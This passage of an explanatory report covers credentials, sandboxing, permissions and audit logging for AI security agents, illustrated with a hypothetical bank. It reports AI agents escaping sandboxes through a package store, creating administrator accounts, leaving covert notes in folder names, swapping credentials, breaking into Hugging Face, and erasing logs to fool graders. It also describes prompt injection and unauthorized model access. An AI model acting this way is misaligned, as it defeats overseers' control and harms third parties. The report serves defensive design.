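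A developer can then publish the scan's code without giving away a lasting secret, and a token in an old log file is useless because it has expired. The weak point is the server, because an intruder who controls it can request new tokens just as the scan does. The cloud company's statement identifies the job but not who controls the server.

Anthropic is moving its customers towards this method, but its published rules on API keys appear to conflict:

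| Tier | What the organisation attests | What the console accepts now | From 15 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Keys replaced at least every seven days | Only keys that expire within seven days | No API keys |
| Red Team Access and Specialized Access | Keys replaced at least every seven days | No API keys | No API keys |

For Defense Access, the two current rules are compatible, although the console's version is stricter. If a developer replaces a key but forgets to cancel the old one, the old key keeps working until its built-in expiry date, if it has one.

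The upper tiers are more confusing, because an applicant promises to replace keys weekly but the console requires keys to be off. Anthropic does not explain the difference. The promise is probably a minimum for the whole organisation, including any keys it uses outside the workspaces with special access, while the console rule applies to those workspaces. A workspace stays inactive until it meets the console's requirements, so a red team that uses the console should expect to have no API keys there.

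OpenAI still uses API keys for Daybreak, and its onboarding guide sets no maximum lifetime for them. For GPT-6 Cyber, it relies on the allowlist, which restricts where a key works. Anthropic instead restricts how long a credential lasts. These methods protect against different kinds of theft, and a customer can reasonably use both. OpenAI customers can give their keys short lifetimes, and Anthropic customers can restrict the network their agents run on.

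### How long a stolen credential stays useful

Suppose a thief copies the credential that the bank's nightly scan uses, and is equally likely to do so at any point in its life. The thief's time depends on when the credential expires and on whether the bank revokes it, which means cancelling it early:

| Credential | Longest use if nobody notices | Average use if nobody notices | Longest use if the bank revokes it after 48 hours |
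|---|---|---|---|
| Key that never expires | No limit | No limit | 48 hours |
| Seven-day key | 7 days | 3.5 days | 48 hours |
| One-hour token | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |

Revocation makes the biggest difference for the key that never expires, because nothing else will disable it. With a seven-day key, revocation cuts the thief's average access from 84 hours to about 41. In five cases out of seven, the thief has the full 48 hours before the key is revoked. In the other two, the key expires first, after 24 hours on average.

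The same arithmetic shows that weekly expiry adds little when a bank detects theft quickly. If a bank reliably notices a theft within two days, the thief has at most 48 hours of access even with a permanent key, and a weekly key shortens that by only about seven hours on average. Weekly expiry is much more valuable to a bank that never notices the theft. A one-hour token would expire almost two days before the bank reacted.

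In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours per run, and a little over five hours at its fastest. An agent sends the model a new request at each step, so it stops when its credential stops working. A stolen credential that lasts seven days would allow ten median runs in a row, while one that lasts an hour would expire less than a fifth of the way through the fastest run. A thief can still do harm in an hour by running many agents at once on smaller tasks, but a spending limit on the project would reduce that risk.

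These figures assume that the thief has only a copy of the credential. A thief who controls the bank's server can obtain a new one-hour token every hour until the bank deletes the rule that lets the server obtain them. Cancelling a token can also fail, because some services check only its signature and expiry time. Those services accept a cancelled token until it expires.

### Removing access

When the tester leaves the bank, disabling her single sign-on account stops her from signing in again. The bank should also end her open sessions and remove her from the role and the workspace, which frees a seat. Then it should replace any API key she could read. OpenAI ties each key to a project, so a key she copied into a script may keep working after her account closes. When a customer moves to a new project, OpenAI's guide says to treat the new setup as not ready while removal of the old project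 is pending.

Providers can also remove access. An individual who turns off OpenAI's extra account security, or no longer has a qualifying physical key, can lose Daybreak approval. To regain it, the user must verify their identity again and reapply, even after fixing the settings. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies.

A contractor's departure is easier to miss than an employee's, because the contractor's employer may know the job has ended well before the company that granted access does.

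### The Mythos Preview access of April 2026

A contractor was central to the best-known case of unauthorized access to a restricted security model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and had been using it regularly. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

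Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The company said it had no evidence that the activity had reached its core systems or gone beyond that vendor, and it did not publicly endorse Bloomberg's account of how the group got in.

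Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* gives the fullest version of that account in its extracts. Bloomberg's source had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software through a company they had done contract work for. The group guessed the new model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models, which a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company, had revealed. The source said the group wanted to play with new models and had built simple websites, avoiding cybersecurity prompts so that Anthropic would not notice. The group also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

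Other outlets differ on the details. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used the credentials of a forum member who worked for the contractor. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* adds that unauthorised users exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to vendors. That claim is weaker because Bloomberg's source described one person who had legitimate permission. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites unnamed people who said the activity took place on an external development platform, not Anthropic's main API.

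It is also unclear whether and when the group lost access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group still had access when the story broke. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had revoked the access. In June, AI Pulse's *US government suspects China-linked group accessed powerful AI model* (2026), a short summary of an article in The Verge, stated that the group had access for two weeks before being "cut off". Two weeks is exactly the time between the launch and Bloomberg's report, so Anthropic may have ended the group's access when the story appeared. But the summary is weak evidence, and Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings.

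The same month, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a source who said the White House suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how it had got in, and nothing public connects it with the forum. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the export controls.

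If Bloomberg's account is right, requiring separate permission for each model would have helped most. The contractor's permission to evaluate some models apparently also worked for Mythos Preview, and the only remaining barrier was the model's unpublished location. Under a rule like OpenAI's, which keeps access off until an administrator grants it, guessing the location correctly would have produced an error message. Denying access by default is an old and basic principle of access control, and a comment in IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) calls the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness".

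Closing the account as soon as the person's work ended might also have stopped it, but the reports leave unclear whether the work had ended. The Next Web describes the person as currently employed by the contractor, while Bloomberg's extract mentions work they "have performed" for the company. If the work was continuing, a review of the account would have found only that its permissions were too broad.

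The other controls would have done less. A physical key does not stop a person who is entitled to sign in, but it makes the account harder to lend to friends, who would need the device or a copied session. Weekly expiry would have forced at least one renewal in two weeks, but a contractor with valid permission could have renewed. An allowlist might have blocked forum members at home, unless their requests passed through the vendor's platform and arrived from an approved address.

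David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. That is a good argument for the seat limits Anthropic now sets, but those limits apply to customers and might not have prevented this case, which reportedly involved a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic. Anthropic required each of the roughly 150 organisations it added in June to meet security requirements first, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026). A provider's suppliers need at least the same checks, since they may get the models before any customer does.

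## What the AI agent itself is allowed to do

Suppose an analyst at the same bank signs in with her security key, turns on Daybreak and asks an agent to look for vulnerabilities in the bank's payments app. The account controls can do little more once the agent starts. It may work for hours without her, and the harm it could do depends on which files, machines and networks it can reach.

### Acting under the analyst's account

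The quickest setup is to run the agent on a user's laptop under the user's own account. This requires no new accounts, and the user's tools already work. But the agent can then open whatever the user can. If the user has access to 40 repositories (stores of source code), email and the system that releases new software, so does the agent, even when its task needs only one repository.

Two engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warn in NIST's *Back to the Future* that agents try to reach goals in ways nobody foresaw. An agent with broad access could delete a whole dataset or codebase in the process.

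A shared account also hides who acted. If the agent deletes code, the code server records that the analyst deleted it. An investigator cannot tell whether she did it herself, told the agent to do it, or knew nothing about it. She could also delete the code herself and blame the agent. Security staff want non-repudiation, meaning that people cannot credibly deny what they did, and a shared account prevents it.

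The alternative is to give the agent its own identity, with a unique name and its own credentials and rights. The agent can prove that identity with a signed statement from the platform it runs on, much as the bank's nightly scan does. The bank can then suspend the agent without locking the analyst out.

A separate identity can cause trouble too if the service receives only the agent's name. Suppose 40 people use one agent, and the bank lets the agent read every repository any of them might need. A junior employee could ask it to read code she is not allowed to open, and the record would name only the agent. NIST therefore recommends tying the agent's identity and rights to the person or system that operates it.

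### A token that names two parties

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service without handing over the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an extension by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If an agent impersonates an analyst, the service that receives the token cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for her.

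To get a delegated token, the agent sends the bank's authorisation server a subject token, which represents the analyst, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The subject token can include a "may_act" field, which names the agent that may act for the analyst. The server checks both tokens against the bank's policy, then issues the delegated token with the analyst in the "sub" field and the agent in the "act" field.

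If the agent sends only the analyst's token, it cannot get a delegation token, and any token it receives will let it impersonate her. The standard lets each organisation choose between delegation and impersonation, so a bank that wants tokens to name both the analyst and the agent must configure its server to require the actor token, which identifies the agent.

The new token is also independent of the old ones. If the bank cancels the analyst's session, the agent's token normally keeps working until it expires, unless the bank has built a way to pass the cancellation on. That is a good reason to keep the agent's tokens short-lived.

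### One repository and one test machine for 60 minutes

At 10:00 the analyst's agent asks for permission to read the payments repository and run code on test machine 4. It should request a separate token for each task because, as Jones and colleagues explain, a request that lists several services and several permissions covers every permission at every service. A combined token could therefore let the agent run code on the code server.

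| Field | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The bank's authorisation server | The bank's authorisation server |
| Person represented ("sub") | The analyst | The analyst |
| Current actor ("act") | Her agent | Her agent |
| Where it works ("aud") | The code server | Test machine 4 |
| Permission ("scope") | Read the payments repository | Run code |
| Expiry ("exp") | 11:00 | 11:00 |

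The server signs both tokens, so the agent cannot alter a field without breaking the signature.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software. Its rules for checking tokens are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which the project revised in July. A service must reject a token issued for a different service. It answers with error 401 if a token is invalid or has expired, and should answer with error 403 if the token is valid but lacks the permission needed. If the bank's two services follow these rules, the hour might go like this:

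| Time | The agent's request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Read a file in the payments repository | Allowed |
| 10:12 | Change that file | 403, the token only permits reading |
| 10:15 | Read the payroll repository | 403, the token covers a different repository |
| 10:20 | Run a test on test machine 4 | Allowed |
| 10:25 | Use the code server's token on test machine 4 | 401, wrong service |
| 10:30 | Ask for a token for the live payment server | The authorisation server refuses to issue one |
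| 11:01 | Read the payments repository again | 401, the token has expired |

These refusals don't depend on the model's judgement, but they only work at services that check tokens. The code on test machine 4 might contact another computer that doesn't require a token. A program that the agent started at 10:59 will also keep running after 11:00, because an expired token only blocks new requests.

A median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy would need 16 of these one-hour tokens in a row. The bank can allow automatic renewal, and its server can reject any renewal if the analyst has left or the agreed test period is over.

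### When the agent asks for more

Under the MCP rules, when an agent gets a 403 (permission denied) error, its software should request a new token that covers the missing permission and all those it requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, points out that long tasks may need additional privileges as new information comes up. This procedure is convenient for office work, but the agent's rights only grow as the task goes on.

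If an agent that looks for vulnerabilities requests access beyond the agreed task, the bank's server should refuse without asking the analyst. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

MCP's authorisation rules are also optional and do not cover tools that run on the same machine as the agent and connect to it directly. Those tools take their credentials from the machine's settings. An analyst who runs everything on a laptop may therefore have none of the protection in the example, even if every tool is advertised as supporting MCP.

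### Standards for agents are unfinished

In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) described NIST's planned project on agent identity in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked the public how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to link an agent's identity to a person's when that person must approve an action. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

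NIST has since published a summary of the responses, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, still invites comments. The practical guide that the project is meant to produce has not appeared. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which US agencies must now use in place of "AI" under an executive order of September 2026.)

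NIST is also preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists one overlay for single agents and one for groups of agents, but both are still proposals. So far NIST has released an outline only for predictive AI, such as a model that scores loan applications.

The "act" field still leaves gaps. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft proposal from April, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing standards offer no consistent way to represent a delegated agent across different kinds of token or to mark whether an actor is a person or a program. A bank that buys tools from several suppliers should check that each tool reads the field and records both names.

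### Limits that hold whatever the model decides

Instructions can keep an agent in bounds most of the time. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often its models compromised systems outside their task during the same kind of test. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when the models ran with the instructions and software that Codex customers get. But searches for vulnerabilities involve many runs. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD alone took a thousand. If one run in ten had gone out of bounds before, a hundredfold drop would still leave about one in a search of that size.

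The bank therefore also needs limits that the agent cannot get around through persuasion or reasoning. The first is to run the agent on an isolated machine. Containers usually share the core of the host computer's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own operating system on simulated hardware, which usually makes escape harder. OpenAI now requires its high-risk research workloads to run in virtual-machine sandboxes.

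Outbound network rules limit where the machine can send data. In July the agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, but a network rule then blocked their direct route to the internet. The sandbox was allowed to fetch software packages from a shared internal store that could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the store and used it to relay their requests to the internet.

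The effectiveness of a rule against internet access therefore depends on which services remain reachable. OpenAI has removed the package store from that research environment and now bars high-risk workloads from indirect as well as direct internet access. It limits network access at two independent layers, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster of machines, and is adding controls to stop a workload from changing its own network rules.

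The bank could copy the packages the agent needs onto test machine 4 in advance and then disconnect it. If that is impractical, it could run a separate store that holds only those packages and has no outside connection. OpenAI also advises its customers to test their sandbox boundaries regularly, since a later change elsewhere in the network may open a new path through them.

Permission profiles are stored sets of limits that the agent's software applies to a task, such as read-only access to one folder and no network connection. OpenAI recommends that Daybreak customers use them to enforce the scope of a task and have a second model review riskier tool calls. Profiles are easy to change between tasks, but they depend on the agent's own software working correctly, so the bank should keep the machine and network limits as a backup.

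### Time, money and a way to stop

OpenAI found that the longer its models could work on a task, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and eventually join a message board that other agents had improvised in the package store. This is a good reason to set a time limit, although hard tasks also take longer, so the effect of time alone is hard to isolate. The bank should set a timer that shuts down the test machine at 11:00, because token expiry will not stop programs that are already running.

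If an agent does too much, a spending limit stops it within the hour. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, a $20 cap would cover the analyst's task but would soon stop an agent that started dozens of helpers.

Staff also need a control that stops the agent immediately, and clear rules for using it. On 27 June an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity, which staff traced to a security evaluation. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The activity continued for a week, until it disabled the package store late on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its security evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

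Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is building tools to halt evaluations for a particular agent or task, and to end them automatically if nobody responds. The rule will interrupt some harmless research, but losing half an hour of work does much less harm than July's break-in did.

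Stopping the agent does not undo what it set up. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. At the bank, the stop control should also cancel the agent's tokens, end any helpers it started and shut down the test machine. Staff then need to look for new accounts, keys and scheduled jobs.

### Rights for sub-agents

An agent often splits a large task among sub-agents, which it starts and directs. Each sub-agent should get only the rights its part of the work requires, and never a right that the parent agent lacks. Its token should expire no later than the parent's, and its spending should count towards the parent's cap.

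Suppose the analyst's agent starts two sub-agents at 10:20. One reads the login code and gets read access to the payments repository until 10:40. The other runs tests and gets access to test machine 4, but not to the repository. If either asks to change the source code, the authorisation server refuses, because the analyst's agent can only read it.

RFC 8693 can record this chain. The "act" field names the sub-agent as the current actor, and a nested "act" field names the parent. But under the standard, a service must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so the code server will not detect a sub-agent that has more rights than its parent. The authorisation server would have to compare their rights when it issues the token, which the standard does not require. NIST mentions an emerging specification, Transaction Tokens, that aims to reduce rights at each step.

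Sub-agents can also combine their rights. If one can read the source code and another can reach the internet, together they could send the code out of the bank. OpenAI's agents swapped credentials on their message board while working on separate evaluation tasks. The bank should therefore apply its network rules to the whole group. It can also use Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties each token to a private key that only one agent holds, so an agent without the key can't use a copied token.

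### Permission to test a target

Daybreak approval lets the bank use a model, but OpenAI also requires explicit authorisation to test someone else's system, and that has to come from the system's owner. If the analyst uses her agent to test a supplier's server without the supplier's consent, she may be committing a crime, even if the provider vetted her employer carefully.

The bank should write down the scope before the agent starts. OpenAI suggests that a first task cover a single repository, branch (one line of development within a repository) or security alert, and that the team name the person who runs it and the person who reviews it. A written scope restrains a human tester who reads it and fears the consequences of breaking it. For an agent, the bank should turn as much of it as possible into settings on other systems:

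| Written scope | Enforceable rule | Where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Read the payments app's source code | Read permission for one repository | Code server |
| Run tests only on machine 4 | Permission for one machine, with all outbound connections blocked | Authorisation server and firewall |
| Work from 10:00 to 11:00 | Token expiry and automatic shutdown | Authorisation server and machine controller |
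| Spend no more than $20 | Spending cap | Account or project that pays for the model |
| Do not view customer data | Only invented records on the test machine | Preparation of the machine |

Software cannot easily enforce the last rule, because a firewall cannot identify which records belong to real customers, so the bank keeps those records off the machine. That approach does not work for instructions that require judgement, such as "Stop if the flaw looks serious", which the bank has to leave to the model and a human reviewer.

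Ordinary OAuth permissions are short labels, often too coarse for a detailed scope. For example, "read code" may cover every repository on the server. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more precise permissions, so the bank could limit the agent to one branch. Network rules usually list addresses instead of owners. If a cloud company reassigns a listed address to another customer, the firewall will let the agent test a stranger's system, so someone should check the list at the start of each test.

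### The cost of tight limits

Tight limits rule out some legitimate research. A flaw in the payments app might appear only when the app exchanges messages with another bank's live system, which the agent cannot reach from test machine 4. Some software will not start without contacting its maker's licence server.

Limits can also accidentally make a task impossible. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. It kept looking for another way, and tried and failed to get online through the package store. Both the network rule and the task were reasonable, but nobody had checked that the task could be done without internet access.

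Tasks that no model could solve had a similar effect in the July incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the ExploitGym evaluation, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. An agent was therefore more than 40 times as likely to bring up a given unsolved task as a given solved one. Looser limits might not have helped, since some of the tasks may have had no solution.

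The bank can avoid part of this problem by testing the setup before a long run to confirm that the agent can reach every file and service the task needs. It should also tell the agent to stop and report when something is missing, and treat that report as an acceptable result.

OpenAI's researchers can get live internet access case by case, through a controlled service, when a task needs it and is not high-risk. The bank could similarly open one address for one afternoon, with the other bank's written consent and a person watching the traffic. The exception needs its own expiry time, or the next agent to use the machine will have the same access.

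## Which actions of an AI tool should be logged

Limits on an agent will sometimes fail, and the bank then needs a record of what happened. An audit record is a stored entry that lists who or what took an action, what the action was, when and where it happened, and its result. The bank has to decide which events to record. In the analyst's one-hour search of the payments app, she types one instruction and the agent may take hundreds of steps. The bank could log only her instruction, every file the test machine opens, or something in between.

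### The general rule for logging

NIST's general catalogue of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, has three rules that apply here. One of them, AU-2, covers which events to log. According to the summary in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 AU-2*, an organisation must identify what its system can log, consult the people who will need the records, choose the event types, write down its reasons and review the choice regularly.

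AU-3 requires each audit record to show what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the people, programs or objects involved. STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records* reproduces NIST's examples, which include time stamps, network addresses, filenames and signs of success or failure.

NIST's control AC-6(9) requires organisations to log the use of privileged functions. *Log Use of Privileged Functions*, STIGViewer's copy of the control, explains that authorised users may misuse these functions, deliberately or by accident, and that outsiders who have taken over an account may misuse them too.

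The three rules work well for a hospital's database administrator. When she types a command to delete a table, the database stores one record with her name on it. The rules work less well for an agent, partly because the number of records depends on what counts as the "privileged function". It could be the moment the analyst turns on reduced safeguards, which gives one record for what may be 15 hours of work, or every request the model answers, which gives thousands of records that nobody will read in full.

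An agent's record needs to identify both the user and the process behind an event, whereas AU-3 accepts either. *AU-3 Content of Audit Records* quotes an optional addition to AU-3 that covers recording which access rule applied and which individual was behind a group account. Recording these details should be compulsory for agents. Before July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the internal package store, so a record that named only the account could not have distinguished one agent from another.

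AU-2 also assumes that an organisation can list the important events in advance. NIST asks organisations to consider the steps in processes that run across several systems, as STIGViewer shows, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, unlike a bank transfer, whose steps are designed beforehand. In July, OpenAI's agents left notes for each other in the names of folders in the package store. Few people would have listed creating a folder as a security event, yet OpenAI's timeline uses a successful request to create one to date the first note to 16:01 UTC on 8 July. The record of that request would have been no use without the folder's name, because the name contained the note.

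### The prompt

The log should include the analyst's prompt, which takes little space to store and shows what she asked for. If the agent later attacks a supplier's server, investigators can first check the prompt to see whether she sent it there.

What a bank's analyst types is poor evidence of what her AI agent did. The agent also works from text she never typed, including the bank's standing instructions, source files and web pages. Someone can hide an instruction in one of those files to redirect the agent, which is called prompt injection, and a log of the analyst's words alone would not explain the agent's behaviour. NIST's planned project on agent identity therefore includes tracking where prompts and other inputs come from, according to Booth and colleagues.

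The main cost of keeping prompts is their sensitivity. They often contain private source code, and a careless user may paste in customer data.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose the analyst's agent asks for a token for the live payment server, and the authorisation server refuses. Unlike the refusal alone, the agent's reasoning might show whether it mistook the live server for a test machine or requested the token to try an exploit on the real system.

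*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, including plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced it. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) proposes that each record show why the agent acted. In its February paper, NIST asked how agents could log their "actions and intent" in a form that others can verify.

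OpenAI has the best evidence that logging a model's reasoning is useful. After the July incident, it reviewed reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs. Some models had tried to fool automated graders by erasing or altering their own outputs and message logs, and had described this very explicitly in their reasoning. These attempts did not affect the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors received. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

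That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI expanded the monitor after the incident, when it knew what to look for. OpenAI's separate system for reviewing risky tool calls would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested, so although the reasoning was useful, the trouble was visible elsewhere too.

A model's reasoning may not be reliable evidence of why it acted. The model generates this text in the same way as any other output, and nothing guarantees that it describes what caused the action. It may omit the real cause or give a plausible justification instead. OpenAI found little sign that its models were trying to deceive human reviewers, so the frankness of their reasoning is weak evidence that a model trying to deceive reviewers would be as frank. The bank's provider may also give it only a summary of the reasoning, or none.

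Logged reasoning also takes a lot of work to protect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log, which includes reasoning, retrieved personal data and details of access tokens, becomes a valuable target. When a tool searches for vulnerabilities, its reasoning may contain a working exploit.

The bank should treat the agent's written reasoning as a lead to check against other records. If the agent writes that it plans to leave the agreed scope, staff should pause it even if it has not yet done so, because an unnecessary pause does little harm. But staff should not clear the agent just because its reasoning gives an innocent explanation. They also should not use the reasoning as the only evidence against the analyst, because a line such as "the user wants the customer records" is the model's guess about what she wants.

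### Tool calls and their effects

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues for logging "policy-relevant actions" instead of everything that happens inside the model. These include tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and handoffs of work between agents.

A tool call is the most useful single unit to log, because it is where the model requests an action outside itself. The record proves that the agent made the request, but it may prove little else. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that notes a database query but not the query's text or the data it returned. An investigator would know that the agent used the database, but not whether it looked up one customer or copied every customer's record.

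Logging every call adds little time. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a tool that checks each call before it runs and writes a protected record, and report that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call across 1,000 calls. At that rate, a hunt with 5,000 tool calls would take about 42 seconds longer. Storage can be a bigger problem, since a single test may produce gigabytes of output. The bank can store the output elsewhere and put a hash of it in the record. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

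Even a complete record of an agent's tool calls can miss the effects of those calls. "Run the test script" is one call, but the script may start 20 programs and delete a folder. The operating system's core, the kernel, handles every file a program opens and every network connection it makes, so a recorder placed there can capture actions missing from the agent's own log. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a recorder that links short-lived programs to the program that started them. It also tracks data when one program writes a file and another reads it later.

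Kernel records show that a program opened a file, but not the prompt or tool call that explains why. *AgentSight* (2025) captures both the agent's traffic with the model and the activity on the machine, so that an investigator can match them.

Kernel event records are also hard to collect well. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compared existing systems and found none that ran efficiently, avoided losing records and connected the events into a usable history. Only eAudit was both efficient and able to avoid losing records, but someone still has to connect the events in its raw output. The bank could reasonably run a kernel recorder on test machine 4, where the agent runs untrusted code, and leave it off ordinary office laptops.

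### Refusals, messages and new permissions

The model may refuse an analyst's request, or a service may refuse the agent's. The provider is better placed to log the model's refusals, and the bank to log the service's. Either record proves an attempt but is weak evidence of motive, since agents often try a wrong path or an expired token by mistake.

Refused attempts are worth logging because they help explain the actions that follow. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log contains only the sent email, nobody can tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

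In a more serious example from OpenAI's timeline, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the package store failed on 6 July, after staff had rebuilt it. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet. The failed attempts had done no harm, but they showed that agents were still looking for a way out. The main drawback of logging failed attempts is noise, because a badly configured agent can repeat the same error thousands of times. The bank can store identical failures as one record with a count and the first and last times.

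Messages between agents are worth logging because the agent that takes an action may not be the one that decided on it. If one agent asks another to delete a file, the file server's record may show only the second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a template for these requests that records both agents, the task that led to the request, the permissions used, and whether the request succeeded, failed or was rejected.

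A message record shows what one agent sent, but not whether the other acted on it. It also misses any channel the bank did not know about, such as the folder names in OpenAI's case. Keeping full messages can be dangerous because they may contain credentials. OpenAI's agents posted working ones on their message board, and a complete copy would have included them. The software that writes the log should remove passwords and tokens before saving a message.

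Working out afterwards who wrote a message is much harder than recording the sender. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can later identify the author. When they removed the agents' identifiers, the method's attribution score was about 22% to 24%, and other methods scored 4% or less.

Permission changes are rarer and usually more important. On 26 June, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the package store at 20:15 UTC and created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes. Responders did not find evidence of an unauthorised account until 5 July. The bank should record each token that its server issues, renews, refuses or cancels, and any change to a role, a firewall rule or the agent's standing instructions. These records cost almost nothing to store.

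They do not show whether the agent used its new rights or should have had them. In June, a flaw caused the package store itself to issue the administrator token, so the store's own record could have looked like an ordinary approval.

### Findings and the people who open them

The bank should also make a log entry whenever an agent creates a finding. The entry shows when the bank first had a report of the flaw and which run produced it. A reviewer still has to check whether the flaw is real, and the log will miss any flaw that the agent mentions without creating a finding. The entry should hold the finding's number and a hash of its contents. It should leave out the exploit, because otherwise anyone who can read the log could copy it.

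The same log should record each time a person opens a finding, even if the AI plays no part, because a finding is useful to an attacker as soon as someone has read it. The record shows which account opened the file, but not whether the account's owner was at the keyboard or photographed the screen. These records should take up little storage, since each one is tiny and few people should be reading findings.

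### A working definition

One simple definition would cover any event that changes or discloses something outside the model, or alters what the agent may do. It leaves out refused attempts, which change nothing, and is unclear about reading, where the information moves into the model. A better version is:

An auditable action is an attempt, successful or not, to change something outside the model, to give information to a person, program or model that did not already have it, or to change an agent's instructions or permissions.

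A prompt counts as an action to log because it changes the agent's instructions. Tool calls almost always count, as do messages to other agents and opening a finding. The agent's reasoning counts only once someone sees it or the agent sends it somewhere, although a provider may have good reason to monitor it earlier.

The definition needs a rule for how much one record covers, because one test may open 10,000 files. A single record can cover everything that one tool call does to one target under one permission. If the call affects a second target, the bank needs a second record.

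Reads of public files should be logged even though the contents are not secret, because they give the model information it did not have before. A short record with the address is enough. The file might contain a hidden instruction, or the agent might not have been meant to reach it. For example, the first internet page that OpenAI's agents opened on 8 July was a public bug tracker. Nothing on the page was sensitive, but agents in that environment should not have been able to reach it.

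A test on an isolated machine should also be logged, since it changes something outside the model. Software testers sometimes feed a program millions of random inputs to see whether it crashes, and logging each one would be pointless. The bank can instead record the program, the number of inputs and any input that caused a crash. An investigator will also want the record to check whether the isolation held, since OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July.

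The hardest case is an exploit that the agent works out but never runs. While the exploit exists only in the model's reasoning, it falls outside the definition of an auditable action. Once the agent writes it to a file, sends it to another agent or shows it to the analyst, it counts, even if nobody uses it. This leaves a gap, because a model could plan an attack in detail without doing anything that must be logged.

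An agent may run an exploit soon after putting it in place. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents built an exploit for Hugging Face's systems and put it in place at 15:31 UTC, and an agent first ran it successfully at 16:07. Under this definition, the log would have recorded the exploit at 15:31, giving 36 minutes' warning. Only a monitor that read the agents' reasoning could have given more. Widening the definition to cover every exploit a model thinks of would be a mistake for most customers, because they may not receive the model's reasoning, and if they did, the exploits in it would fill their logs.

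### Ten records from one hunt

Suppose the bank has approved the analyst's hunt under ticket 81. Token A lets her agent read the payments repository, and token B lets it run code on test machine 4. A shortened log might look like this:

| No. | Time | Person | Agent | Authorisation | Target | Action | Result | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | Analyst | Main | Ticket 81 | Main agent | Start hunt | Started | None |
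| 2 | 10:00 | Analyst | Main | Ticket 81 | Authorisation server | Request tokens | A and B issued | 1 |
| 3 | 10:05 | Analyst | Main | Token A | Login file, payments repository | Read | Succeeded | 1 |
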